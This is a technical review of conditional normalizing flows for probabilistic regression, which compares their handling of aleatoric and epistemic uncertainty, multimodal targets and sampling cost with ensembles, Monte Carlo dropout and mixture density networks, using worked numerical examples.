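# Normalizing flows for predictive uncertainty in regression, and their sampling cost compared with ensembles and dropout

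## Predicting a distribution instead of a single number

Regression predicts a continuous quantity, the target y, from an input x, such as tomorrow's electricity demand from today's weather, or the positions of a person's joints from a radar signal. A standard neural network for regression returns one number for each input, while a probabilistic one returns a predictive distribution over all the values y might take. This distribution estimates the conditional density p(y|x), the true distribution of targets among cases with that input. A user can use it to find an interval for y, the chance of crossing a threshold, or the odds between two quite different outcomes. Normalizing flows, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout can all produce such a distribution from a neural network, but they model different sources of uncertainty, so comparing them takes some care.

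Most regression networks minimise the squared error, the average of (y − f(x))². Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) note in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, that the best possible f under this loss is the mean of y given x, whatever shape p(y|x) has. Predicting the mean works when targets cluster around one value but can fail when several separate values are correct, because their average need not be correct itself, as Bishop (1994) pointed out in *Mixture Density Networks*. One of his test problems was a robot arm that can reach the same point in two poses, where averaging the joint angles of the two poses puts the hand somewhere else.

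The smallest step beyond a single number is a network with two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), read as a Gaussian. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the log of the density the model gave to the observed target:

$$-\log p(y|x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \text{constant}$$

A larger predicted variance reduces the penalty for an error but increases the log term in the loss, so the network cannot minimize the loss by predicting enormous variance everywhere. The network learns the uncertainty from the size of its errors, so the training data needs no uncertainty labels.

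### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in y that remains for a given x however much data one collects. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself, which more data would reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by comparing whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give each answer a 50% chance in both cases. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but nothing they could learn beforehand would tell them how the coin will land.

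They also divide epistemic uncertainty into approximation uncertainty, which is doubt about which member of a chosen family of models is best given limited data, and model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the family contains anything close to the truth. Ensembles and dropout address approximation uncertainty. The difference between approximation and model uncertainty matters a lot in regression.

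Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only with the inputs at hand. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two overlapping classes that separate cleanly once a second feature is added, and *JUCAL* (2026), on calibrating classifiers, notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) makes a harsher criticism, arguing that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several quantities that differ in general. Some define epistemic uncertainty through densities, others through information or variance, and the popular information-based estimates can be far off with finite data. This criticism seems right, but it matters less when comparing flows with ensembles, where narrow definitions are enough: aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of p(y|x) given the recorded inputs, and epistemic uncertainty is doubt about which density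 is the right one.

### Flows, ensembles and dropout

A conditional normalizing flow produces draws of y by passing draws from a simple base distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, through an invertible map that depends on x. Inverting the map for an observed y gives the exact density the model assigns to that value, by the change-of-variables formula, so training can minimise the negative log-likelihood directly. The density can be skewed or have several peaks, and the modeller does not have to choose its family in advance. For example, *You Only Flow Once* (2026) uses a conditional flow to estimate human poses from radar point clouds. A single trained flow has one set of weights, so it describes aleatoric uncertainty but not how much its predicted density would change with another training run or other data.

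A deep ensemble averages the predictive distributions of several separately trained networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed it in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as a simpler substitute for Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over weights. In their method, each network outputs a mean and a variance, starts from its own random weights and sees the full dataset in its own random order. They recommend five networks by default. Giving each network its own resample of the data, the classic way to make an ensemble diverse, made their results worse. The networks' predictions tend to disagree more far from the training data, and the size of the disagreement is used to measure epistemic uncertainty.

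Monte Carlo dropout gets varied predictions from a single network. Dropout switches off random units at each training step to reduce overfitting. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), Gal and Ghahramani kept it on at prediction time, running the same input through the network T times with different units off each time and pooling the outputs. They derived this as approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of functions. The method works on an unmodified network already trained with dropout. In their regression version, each pass yields a Gaussian whose variance is the same for all inputs. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), Kendall and Gal had each pass predict a variance for the input as well as a mean, so that one model covered both noise in the data and uncertainty about the weights.

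So an ensemble member and a dropout pass usually both output a Gaussian, and the pooled prediction is an equal-weight mixture of Gaussians. With M members (or M passes), the mixture has mean μ\* equal to the average of the individual means, and variance

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2$$

The first sum is the average spread that the members predict, the aleatoric part. The second is the disagreement between their means, the epistemic part. One can split entropy similarly when the densities are not Gaussian. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then replace the mixture with one Gaussian of the same mean and variance, because its quantiles are easier to compute.

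The Gaussian is only a convention here. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested using a richer output distribution when a Gaussian is too restrictive. *Normalizing Flow Ensembles for Rich Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Modeling* (Berry and Meger, 2023) builds ensembles whose members are flows.

### An example with two branches

Berry and Meger test their models on, among other things, a small artificial dataset that one can work through by hand. Draw x, toss a fair coin, and set

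$$y = \begin{cases} 10\sin x + e & \text{heads} \\ 10\cos x + 20 - x + e & \text{tails} \end{cases}$$

where e is standard normal noise. The models see x and y but never the coin. In the training data x follows an exponential distribution, so examples thin out as x grows.

At x = 1 the two branches centre on 8.4 and 24.4, each with a standard deviation of 1, so outcomes form two tight clusters with almost nothing in between. An ideal network trained on squared error predicts the mean, 16.4, where the true density is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The best a network with a Gaussian output can do is a mean of 16.4 and a variance of 1 + 7.99² = 64.9, or a standard deviation of 8.06. All of that variance is aleatoric, but recording the coin toss as an input would reduce it from 64.9 to 1, which again shows that extra features can reduce aleatoric variance.

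Now ask each description for a 90% prediction.

| 90% prediction at x = 1 | Region | Total width | True share of outcomes inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with the correct mean and variance | 3.2 to 29.7 | 26.5 | almost 100% |
| True 5% and 95% quantiles | 7.1 to 25.7 | 18.6 | 90% |
| Two pieces of highest true density | 6.8 to 10.1 and 22.8 to 26.0 | 6.6 | 90% |

The Gaussian interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean, so wide that it contains practically every outcome. Each branch holds half the probability, so the true 5% quantile is the 10% point of the lower branch, 1.28 below its centre, and the upper end mirrors it. The interval between the true quantiles contains 90% of outcomes but still spans the empty middle, as any single interval with that coverage must, however good the model. Dropping the middle and keeping the central 90% of each branch leaves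 two pieces of 3.3 each, a quarter of the Gaussian's width.

The same loss shows up in likelihood. At x = 1, the Gaussian's average negative log-likelihood is ½ ln(2πe × 64.9) = 3.505 nats (a nat is a unit of natural logarithm). The true density's is ½ ln(2πe) + ln 2 = 2.112 nats, where the ln 2 comes from not knowing the coin's outcome. The difference of 1.39 nats means that the true density is typically about four times as high as the Gaussian's at the observed target. For well-separated branches a distance d apart, the loss is roughly ½ ln(1 + d²/4) − ln 2, which grows only with the logarithm of the distance. At x = 0, where the branches are 30 apart, it is about 2.0 nats.

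Training an ensemble of Gaussians doesn't fix this, even though an ensemble could in principle represent the correct distribution, a mixture of two Gaussians. Each member trains separately on the same loss, which has its minimum at mean 16.4 and variance 64.9. If five members all reach that minimum, the disagreement term in the variance formula is zero, and their average is the same wrong Gaussian. Consistent with this, Berry and Meger found that neither the Gaussian ensemble nor Monte Carlo dropout captured the two branches, while their flow ensembles did.

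The vanishing disagreement is arguably worse than the bad fit, because it can be mistaken for confidence. Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression*, studied a similar two-outcome problem with three kinds of output: a Gaussian of fixed variance, a Gaussian whose variance depends on x, and a flow. They also gave the fixed-variance version a Bayesian treatment, with a distribution over its weights. Its estimated epistemic uncertainty almost disappeared within the range of the data, since the network had correctly found the mean. They illustrate the problem with a car where a lane splits in two. The mean of "steer left" and "steer right" is the divider, and a model of this kind steers toward it while estimating almost no uncertainty about its weights. Approximation uncertainty really is gone in that case, but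 model uncertainty remains, and disagreement between similar networks cannot reveal it.

Berry and Meger's measurements on the two-branch data also favor flows, but they are harder to interpret than the arithmetic. Their score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, the same quantity as the 1.39 nats above, averaged over 50 test inputs. Each model started with 100 data points and chose ten more per round. After 100 rounds, the Gaussian ensemble scored 1.51, dropout 1.49, and the two types of flow ensemble 0.18 and 0.14. However, the Gaussian ensemble also scored worse on a companion dataset whose noise is exactly Gaussian at every x, though wider at some inputs than at others. It scored 1.45 there, compared with 0.30 and 0.38 for the flow ensembles. The shape of the density cannot explain that gap, so something else (the fitting, or the points each model picked) must have contributed,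 and may have contributed on the two-branch data as well. A single flow, choosing its points by total entropy, reached only 1.07 on the two-branch data, and its results varied widely between random seeds, so a model that can represent two branches may still fail to learn them from a thousand or so examples.

### When a Gaussian or a mixture is enough

In many problems, the outcome has only one branch. If the inputs determine the outcome up to measurement noise, a Gaussian whose variance depends on x is a sensible model, and an ensemble of such models adds epistemic uncertainty with no other changes. A Gaussian can also be enough when the density has an odd shape but the decision doesn't depend on it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that variance is the relevant measure of uncertainty for a decision-maker whose loss is the squared error, and at x = 1 the fitted Gaussian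 has exactly the right mean and variance. But it is a poor model when the decision depends on the probability of a particular range. It gives 57% probability to values between 10.1 and 22.8, where the true figure is 5%.

When there are a few distinct branches, the simpler rival to a flow is the mixture density network, which Bishop introduced in 1994. One network outputs the weights, means and variances of K Gaussians:

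$$p(y|x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k(x)\, \mathcal{N}(y;\, \mu_k(x), \sigma_k^2(x)), \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k(x) = 1$$

This looks like the ensemble formula, but the K components are trained together on one likelihood. Once one component covers the lower branch, moving another to the upper branch raises that likelihood. With K = 2, weights of one half, means of 8.4 and 24.4 and variances of 1, the network matches the true distribution at x = 1 exactly. The two-branch example therefore shows what a single Gaussian misses, but it gives little reason to prefer a flow to a mixture.

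In *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows*, Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) argue for mixture density networks. They compared them with conditional flow matching, which is related to normalizing flows and moves samples continuously along a learned velocity field. In one test, the network sees a system's starting point but not the parameter that determines whether the system settles or diverges. With 50 training examples, the mixture's negative log-likelihood on test data was 85.6, against 691.2 for flow matching. With 10,000 examples, the two were about equal. They also describe a defect in flows that more data doesn't remove. A smooth invertible map cannot split a connected distribution into separate pieces, so a flow that starts from one Gaussian must leave a little probability between the two outcomes, and some of its samples will fall there.

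The bridge argument applies to any normalizing flow used for regression that has a smooth map and a connected base distribution. The data-efficiency result is less certain to carry over, because Guilhoto and colleagues attribute it partly to flow matching not optimising the density directly, whereas a standard normalizing flow does. They say they did not run a comparison with normalizing flows. Their test problems also tend to have a few roughly Gaussian branches, the kind of problem on which a mixture should do best.

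The modeller has to choose K, the number of components in a mixture. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, notes that too few components limit what the model can express, while too many increase computation and make training unstable. Components can also collapse during training. A sum of a few Gaussians is an awkward way to describe a curved or strongly skewed density, especially when y has many dimensions. Even with two-dimensional targets, a modeller who plots one coordinate at a time can see no reason to use anything richer than a Gaussian. Cervera and colleagues built an example with two separate peaks whose projection on each axis looks like an ordinary Gaussian. A flow doesn't require choosing the number of peaks in advance, but Cervera and colleagues say it takes more memory and running time, is harder to optimise, and probably needs more data to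 find the right density.

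## How a conditional flow represents a density

A conditional flow uses an invertible map t, where y = t(z; x), with inverse f, where z = f(y; x). The point z in the base distribution is called the latent vector of y. Sampling y requires only t. Computing the density of an observed y requires f and the amount by which the map stretches space around that point.

### The change-of-variables formula

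Leave x aside for now, and suppose that y is a single number and t is increasing. A narrow interval of latent values from z to z + dz contains probability p_Z(z) dz, where p_Z is the base density. The map carries this interval to one from y to y + dy, where dy = t′(z) dz. Because t is invertible, every draw from the first interval lands in the second, and no other draw does. The two intervals therefore contain the same probability, p(y) dy = p_Z(z) dz, and dividing by dy gives the density:

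$$p(y) = \frac{p_Z(z)}{|t'(z)|} = p_Z(f(y))\,|f'(y)|, \qquad z = f(y)$$

The absolute value is needed because a decreasing map has a negative derivative. The density falls where the map stretches, because the same probability is spread over a wider interval, and rises where the map compresses.

A small example can be worked by hand. Let z be standard normal, and let y = z for negative z and y = 3z otherwise. To find the density at y = 3, go back to z = 1, where the base density is 0.242, and divide by the slope of 3 to get 0.081. The chance that y exceeds 3 doesn't require the density at all, since y exceeds 3 exactly when z exceeds 1, which has probability 0.159. Half of the probability still lies on each side of zero, but the map spreads the upper half three times as widely, so the median is 0 and the mean is 0.80. Two straight pieces are enough to turn a symmetric distribution into a skewed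 one. (They also leave a jump at zero, where the density falls from 0.399 to 0.133. A smooth map would not.)

With d targets, z and y are both vectors of length d, and the slope becomes the Jacobian J, the d × d matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs of t with respect to its inputs. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the map enlarges a small volume around z, so

$$p(y) = p_Z(z)\,\left|\det J_t(z)\right|^{-1} = p_Z(f(y))\,\left|\det J_f(y)\right|$$

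The map y₁ = 2z₁, y₂ = z₁ + 3z₂ turns a unit square into a parallelogram whose area, 6, is the determinant. It sends the point z = (1, 1) to y = (2, 4), where the density is the base density at z divided by 6, or 0.0585/6 ≈ 0.0098. The z₁ term in the second equation makes the two targets correlated but doesn't affect the determinant. In their review *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) note that computing the determinant of an arbitrary Jacobian takes time proportional to d³, which is why most flows use layers whose determinants are much faster to compute.

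### Stacking layers

It is hard to design a single map that is flexible, invertible and cheap to differentiate. Flows get around this by composing K simple maps. Start from h₀ = z, compute h_k = t_k(h_{k−1}) for each layer in turn, and end with y = h_K. The composition of invertible maps is invertible, and its Jacobian determinant is the product of the layers' determinants, which becomes a sum after taking logs:

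$$\log p(y) = \log p_Z(z) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\left|\det J_{t_k}(h_{k-1})\right|$$

Applying the kinked map from the example twice sends z = 1 to 3 and then to 9, with a slope of 3 each time. The log density at y = 9 is −1.419 − 1.099 − 1.099 = −3.616, so the density is 0.242/9 ≈ 0.027. Computation grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the total slope is the product of the layers' slopes.

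With a suitable map, a flow can represent almost any density. For a single target, the exact map is

$$t(z) = F^{-1}(\Phi(z))$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z, and F is the same function for the target. The map sends each quantile of the base to the same quantile of the target. Papamakarios and colleagues extend the construction to d targets by treating one coordinate at a time, each given those before it, provided the target density is positive everywhere and suitably smooth. But they caution that this is only a statement about which densities a flow can represent. Training may not find the right map, and the map may be very awkward, as it is when the target has separate branches.

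### From density estimation to regression

Papamakarios and colleagues credit the modern idea to Tabak and Turner, who introduced the term "normalizing flow" in 2013 and defined a flow as a composition of simple maps, following earlier work by Tabak and Vanden-Eijnden. "Flow" refers to the path that samples take through these maps, and "normalizing" refers to the inverse direction, which turns data into draws from the base distribution, usually a normal one. Rippel and Adams built such maps from deep networks, also in 2013, and Rezende and Mohamed used flows for approximate Bayesian inference in 2015.

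Trippe and Turner used conditional flows in 2018 for regression with a single target, according to *Structured Output Learning with Conditional Generative Flows* (2019), which extended them to high-dimensional labels. *Learning Likelihoods with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (Winkler, Worrall and colleagues, 2019) used a conditional flow to predict a high-resolution image from a low-resolution one, and compared it with a model of similar size that treats all pixel values as independent given the input. On images 32 pixels wide, the flow's negative log-likelihood was 3.01 bits per dimension, against 4.00 for the independent model. On images 64 pixels wide, it was 2.90 against 3.61. The flow presumably did better both because it can represent dependence between pixels and because it allows a more flexible distribution for each pixel.

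### Where the input enters

In the model of Winkler and colleagues, x enters in two places, the base distribution and the map:

$$p(y|x) = p_Z\big(f(y;x)\,\big|\,x\big)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f(y;x)}{\partial y}\right|$$

The base is a Gaussian whose mean and variance are functions of x. The map's layers scale and shift their inputs by amounts that also depend on x. The derivative is with respect to y, with x fixed, so the map has to be invertible between z and y, but x can pass through any network. Winkler and colleagues use a large network (the backbone) to turn x into features, then feed these to each small network inside the flow head. *Conditional Normalizing Flows for Forward and Backward Joint State and Parameter Estimation* (2026) describes conditioning both the base and every layer as the usual practice.

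A Gaussian base with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) is equivalent to a standard Gaussian variable z followed by the layer μ(x) + σ(x)z, so a map that depends on x can do everything such a base does.

If x enters only through a Gaussian base, every input shares one map, which stretches the same values of y each time. In the two-branch data, the middle of the gap between the branches moves from 16.4 at x = 1 to 4.3 at x = 3, and a fixed map cannot follow that shift. Making the map depend on x therefore matters more than making the base depend on it. *CONTRA* (Fang, Tan and Huang, 2026), a method for building prediction regions from flows, keeps the base independent of x so that latent vectors from different inputs are comparable and can be pooled to correct the flow's coverage.

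The simplest conditional flow has a standard Gaussian base and a single affine layer, y = μ(x) + σ(x)z with σ(x) positive. Its slope is σ(x), and its inverse is z = (y − μ(x))/σ(x), so the formula gives

$$p(y|x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}\right)$$

This is ordinary Gaussian regression with the two-output network from the previous section. For a single target, adding more affine layers still gives a Gaussian, because an affine function of an affine function is affine. Representing a non-Gaussian density for one target requires a nonlinear map. With several targets, the scale and shift for one coordinate can depend on the others, and a stack of such layers can produce densities that are far from Gaussian.

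### The likelihood loss

Training adjusts the weights θ of the backbone and the flow head to minimise the average negative log-likelihood of the observed targets. For a standard Gaussian base, −log p_Z(z) is ½‖z‖² plus a constant, so Zeng, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Multi-fidelity Closure via Conditional Normalizing Flows*, write the loss as

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\|z_i\|^2 - \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f_\theta(y_i;x_i)}{\partial y_i}\right|\right], \qquad z_i = f_\theta(y_i;x_i)$$

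omitting the constant (d/2) log 2π. The first term rewards maps that send the observed targets close to the centre of the base distribution. On its own, it would favor squeezing every target to z = 0, but the second term grows without limit as the inverse map shrinks volumes. In the kinked example, a target of y = 3 has z = 1 and an inverse slope of 1/3, so its loss is 0.5 + 1.099 = 1.599. Restoring the constant of 0.919 gives 2.518, which is −log 0.081 up to rounding.

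Minimising this loss also minimises a distance of sorts from the truth. Write p\* for the true conditional density. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from p\* to the model, averaged over inputs, is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x)\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p^*(y|x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

The first term on the right does not depend on θ, and the second is the expected negative log-likelihood. The two objectives therefore differ by a constant, and the same θ minimizes both. If the flow can represent p\* exactly, its minimum expected loss is the entropy of the targets. At x = 1 in the two-branch example, this is the 2.112 nats calculated earlier. The average loss over a training set is only an estimate of the expected loss, so a flexible flow can overfit and bring its training loss below the entropy.

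Papamakarios and colleagues show that the divergence between the true and modelled densities of y equals the divergence between the distribution of the latent vectors f(y) and the base distribution. A flow that fits perfectly therefore turns the real targets into standard Gaussian noise for every input. If the latents deviate from that distribution or depend on the input, the predicted density is wrong.

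The divergence weights errors by the true density, so it heavily penalizes a flow that gives almost no density to a region where targets occur, but only slightly penalizes one that moves a small share ε of its probability to a region where they never occur. That move multiplies the density elsewhere by 1 − ε, which raises the loss by about ε nats, or about 0.01 nats for 1% of the probability.

### Training and sampling, step by step

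Training runs the map from targets to latents. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and run the backbone on each xᵢ to get its features.
2. Pass each yᵢ back through the flow layers, last layer first, using the features to set each layer's parameters. This gives zᵢ. Add up the log-determinants along the way.
3. Compute the loss from the zᵢ and the summed log-determinants.
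4. Compute the gradient of the loss and update the weights of the backbone and the flow head.

Sampling runs the other way:

1. Run the backbone once on the input x.
2. Draw z from the base distribution.
3. Pass z forward through the flow layers, with the same features, to get one draw of y.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for as many draws as needed.

Training uses only f, which maps observed outcomes to the base distribution, while sampling uses its inverse, t. Some layer types compute one direction much faster than the other, so the choice of layers depends on whether users mainly need densities or samples.

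Zeng and colleagues follow these steps to correct a low-compute simulation of a swirling fluid. Their input x is the set of ten coefficients that the low-compute model predicts for the next moment, and y is the ten that an accurate simulation would give. They draw a correction, feed the result back into the low-compute model, and repeat to the end of the run. They do many runs to get a mean forecast and a spread.

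A second version, trained to predict the difference y − x instead of y itself, was consistently more accurate. Adding x back is a shift with a Jacobian determinant of 1, which the first flow could in principle have learned. The improvement therefore suggests that accuracy depends on how easily a flow can learn its map as well as on which maps it can represent.

### The bridge between modes

The awkward maps come from targets with separate branches. Return to the two-branch data at x = 1, with its two equal clusters around 8.4 and 24.4. The exact map from a standard normal z must send negative z to the lower branch and positive z to the upper one, and it must cross the gap without a break. Its slope at any point is the base density divided by the target density. At the midpoint, this is

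$$t'(0) = \frac{p_Z(0)}{p(16.4)} = e^{7.99^2/2} \approx 7.5 \times 10^{13}$$

An exact map exists because both branches have Gaussian tails that reach across the gap, so the density there never falls to zero. *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* (2025) makes this point about Gaussian mixtures and identifies extreme stretching as the real obstacle. An exact match is impossible only if the density between the branches is zero.

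*Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (Cornish, Caterini and colleagues, 2019) proved the general result. It measures stretching by the bi-Lipschitz constant, the smallest M for which the map changes no distance by more than a factor of M in either direction. When the base distribution and the target cover regions with different topologies, such as one piece and two pieces, a flow can approach the target arbitrarily closely only if M grows without limit. A corollary shows that a close approximation also needs a large M for targets like the two-branch one, which cover the whole line but concentrate almost all of their probability in separate pieces.

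The slope reaches 10¹⁴ only at the exact midpoint of the gap, where almost no outcomes fall. The middle eight units of the gap, from y = 12.4 to 20.4, are at least four standard deviations from both branches and contain about 0.003% of actual outcomes. To reproduce that figure, the map has to cross them within a latent interval about 0.00008 wide, at an average slope of roughly 100,000. If a trained flow instead crosses at a slope of S, its density there is about 0.4/S, and the eight units contain a probability of about 3.2/S. At a slope of 1,000, the flow puts 0.3% of its draws in the gap, about one in 300, and this thin stretch of misplaced probability is called the bridge.

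Training does little to remove the bridge, because 0.3% of misplaced probability adds only about 0.003 nats to the loss. An experiment by Guilhoto and colleagues seems to show how little a bridge affects the likelihood. They fitted the inverse of a wavy function, where several separate inputs can produce the same observation. With 500 training examples, flow matching had a better negative log-likelihood on test data than the mixture density network, 0.124 against 0.235. Yet even with 10,000 examples, flow matching left too much probability between the branches. The average likelihood is therefore a poor test for bridges, and it makes more sense to check directly for draws in the gap.

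Standard flows also produce bridges. In *Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows* (2021), Schölkopf, Stimper and Hernández-Lobato trained an eight-layer flow on a two-dimensional target with several peaks, and the learned density had a filament joining the peaks. The review *Variations and Relaxations of Normalizing Flows* (2023) calls this effect "smearing".

#### What helps

Adding layers can make the map steeper because the layers' slopes multiply. If each layer can stretch by a factor of at most 2, seventeen layers can reach a slope of 100,000, and 47 can reach the full slope at the midpoint. Cornish and colleagues illustrate this with residual flows, whose layers have a fixed limit on stretching. A flow with ten layers visibly placed some probability outside the target, and one with a hundred did better but needed much more computation. Most other kinds of layer have no fixed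 limit, so a steep map doesn't always require many layers. Berry and Meger fitted the two-branch data with ensembles of flows that each had just one layer, a flexible curve made of cubic pieces.

Steep maps, however, amplify rounding errors. Near the midpoint of the exact map, an error of 10⁻⁷ in z, typical of single-precision arithmetic, moves y by almost 3 units. Cornish and colleagues point out that a mathematically invertible flow can stop being invertible on a computer during training, which casts doubt on the densities computed from it. Limiting the stretching would prevent this, but the flow then could not closely approximate targets with separate pieces.

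A different remedy is to start from a base that already has several peaks. With a base of two Gaussians centred on 8.4 and 24.4, the map at x = 1 can leave every point unchanged. This flow is a mixture density network, and adding layers after the mixture can make each peak non-Gaussian. On a target of eight Gaussian peaks arranged in a ring, Schölkopf and colleagues found that replacing the Gaussian base with a mixture of ten Gaussians lowered the divergence between flow and target from 0.090 to 0.060. They also proposed a base that draws from a Gaussian and keeps or rejects each draw using a small network, which lowered the divergence to 0.043. But its normalising constant has to be estimated, so the density is no longer exact, and sampling takes extra draws because some are rejected.

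A flow with a mixture base can still fail, because it has to match the base's peaks to those of the target. *Marginal Flow* (2025), which proposes a model without an invertible map, argues that flows struggle with this matching. In regression, the number of branches and their probabilities can change with x, so the mixture weights should also depend on x. The modeller also has to choose the number of peaks in the base, as with a mixture density network.

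A model can also use a weighted sum of several flows' densities, so that each flow covers one branch and none has to cross a gap. The density is still exact. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) does this to estimate the reliability of engineered systems, and in a test with four equal Gaussian peaks, separate components covered the separate peaks. Cornish and colleagues extend this to a continuous family of maps, choosing one at random for each draw. Their ten-layer model outperformed a standard residual flow with a hundred layers, but it gives only a lower bound on the likelihood.

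#### When the bridge matters

Moving 0.3% of the probability makes little difference for many purposes. It changes the predicted chance of any event by at most 0.3 percentage points, which is usually much less than the error from limited training data, and it hardly changes means and wide intervals.

The bridge does matter when the event of interest lies in the gap, because the relative error there is large. In the example, a flow with a slope of 1,000 overstates the probability of an outcome in the middle eight units by a factor of about 100. The bridge also matters when each draw has to be valid on its own. Guilhoto and colleagues give the example of a model that places a particle inside a barrier the particle could never enter. For the car at a fork in the lane, a planner that acts on a single draw would steer toward the divider about once in 300 times if its flow had a bridge of this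 size. That is far better than a Gaussian centred on the divider, but it is still unacceptable for driving, so a mixture base or an explicit check on the draws would be worth adding.

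## Choosing and training the flow

When a flow layer is slow in one direction, the delay comes from sequential network evaluations, where each run of a network must wait for an earlier one to finish. The number of sequential evaluations doesn't depend on the batch size, because a graphics processor can score thousands of targets or produce thousands of draws in parallel. These evaluations run the small networks inside the flow head, not the backbone.

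### Layer types

The formulas below treat each layer as a complete flow from z to y, with d targets.

An affine coupling layer splits z into two parts. It copies z_a and rescales and shifts z_b:

$$y_a = z_a, \qquad y_b = m(z_a,x) + e^{s(z_a,x)} \odot z_b, \qquad \log|\det J_t| = \sum_j s_j(z_a,x)$$

where ⊙ multiplies element by element. The networks m and s can be anything, because nobody ever has to invert them. Since y_a equals z_a, running them on y_a gives the same shift and scale, and z_b = (y_b − m) ⊙ e^{−s}. For example, with m = 2z_a and s = ln 3, the point (1, 1) goes to (1, 5), and the inverse computes (5 − 2)/3 = 1. Each layer takes one network evaluation in either direction. It leaves z_a untouched, so the next layer has to transform those coordinates.

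A masked autoregressive layer transforms all d coordinates. The shift and scale for each one depend on the targets before it:

$$z_j = \big(y_j - \mu_j(y_{<j},x)\big)\,e^{-\alpha_j(y_{<j},x)}, \qquad \log|\det J_f| = -\sum_{j=1}^{d}\alpha_j(y_{<j},x)$$

No z_j depends on a later target, so the Jacobian is triangular and its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. Zeng and colleagues use these layers for their ten fluid coefficients, with a network whose connections are cut so that output j depends only on earlier targets. When y is known, one run of the network gives all the shifts and scales. Sampling is slower because it uses the inverse, y_j = μ_j + e^{α_j} z_j, where μ_j and α_j depend on the targets before y_j. The layer therefore produces the targets one at a time, which takes d evaluations of the network.

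*Generative Models* (2026) describes coupling layers as restricted autoregressive layers. In a coupling layer, z_b depends on z_a, but the coordinates of z_b don't influence each other within the layer. They can therefore be sampled in parallel, though the flow usually needs more layers to represent the same density. The order of the targets matters in both designs, so modellers usually permute them between layers.

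An inverse autoregressive layer makes the shifts and scales depend on earlier latent coordinates:

$$y_j = \mu_j(z_{<j},x) + e^{\alpha_j(z_{<j},x)}\,z_j, \qquad \log|\det J_t| = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\alpha_j(z_{<j},x)$$

All of z is available at the start of a draw, so one evaluation is enough. Scoring an observed y is now slow, because computing each z_j requires the ones before it. The layer can score its own draws with no extra computation, since their latents are already known. But likelihood training needs the density of observed targets at every step, which makes the layer a poor default for regression.

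A rational-quadratic spline replaces the straight line in a coupling or autoregressive layer with a flexible increasing curve. The network outputs the positions of several knots and the slope δ at each. Between knots k and k + 1, write ξ for the fraction of the way z has travelled across the interval and s for the average slope, (y_{k+1} − y_k)/(z_{k+1} − z_k). Then

$$y = y_k + \frac{(y_{k+1}-y_k)\big(s\xi^2+\delta_k\xi(1-\xi)\big)}{D}, \qquad D = s+(\delta_k+\delta_{k+1}-2s)\,\xi(1-\xi)$$

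$$\frac{dy}{dz} = \frac{s^2\big(\delta_{k+1}\xi^2+2s\xi(1-\xi)+\delta_k(1-\xi)^2\big)}{D^2}$$

The log-determinant is the sum of the log slopes over the transformed coordinates. Suppose an interval runs from 0 to 1 in z and from 0 to 2 in y, with a slope of 1 at both knots. Its midpoint maps to y = 1 with a slope of 2.67, so the curve steepens in the middle, which lowers the density there. Inverting the curve means solving a quadratic equation, which requires no network evaluation. Splines therefore add flexibility without changing the number of sequential steps.

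A continuous flow has no separate layers. A network v gives a velocity at each point and time, and a draw follows that velocity from z at time 0 to y at time 1:

$$\frac{dh_t}{dt} = v(h_t,t,x), \qquad \log p(y|x) = \log p_Z(z) - \int_0^1 \operatorname{div} v(h_t,t,x)\,dt$$

The divergence, div v, is the sum of the derivatives ∂v_j/∂h_j, and its integral is the log-determinant of the whole map. If v = ah for a single target, the flow maps z to e^a z and the integral is a, the log of the slope. Both directions take as many evaluations as the differential-equation solver requires. Scoring also needs the divergence, and computing it exactly takes about d extra backward passes at each step. A random estimate takes one pass, but OuYang, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps* that keeping its precision constant may take computation that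 grows with the square of d.

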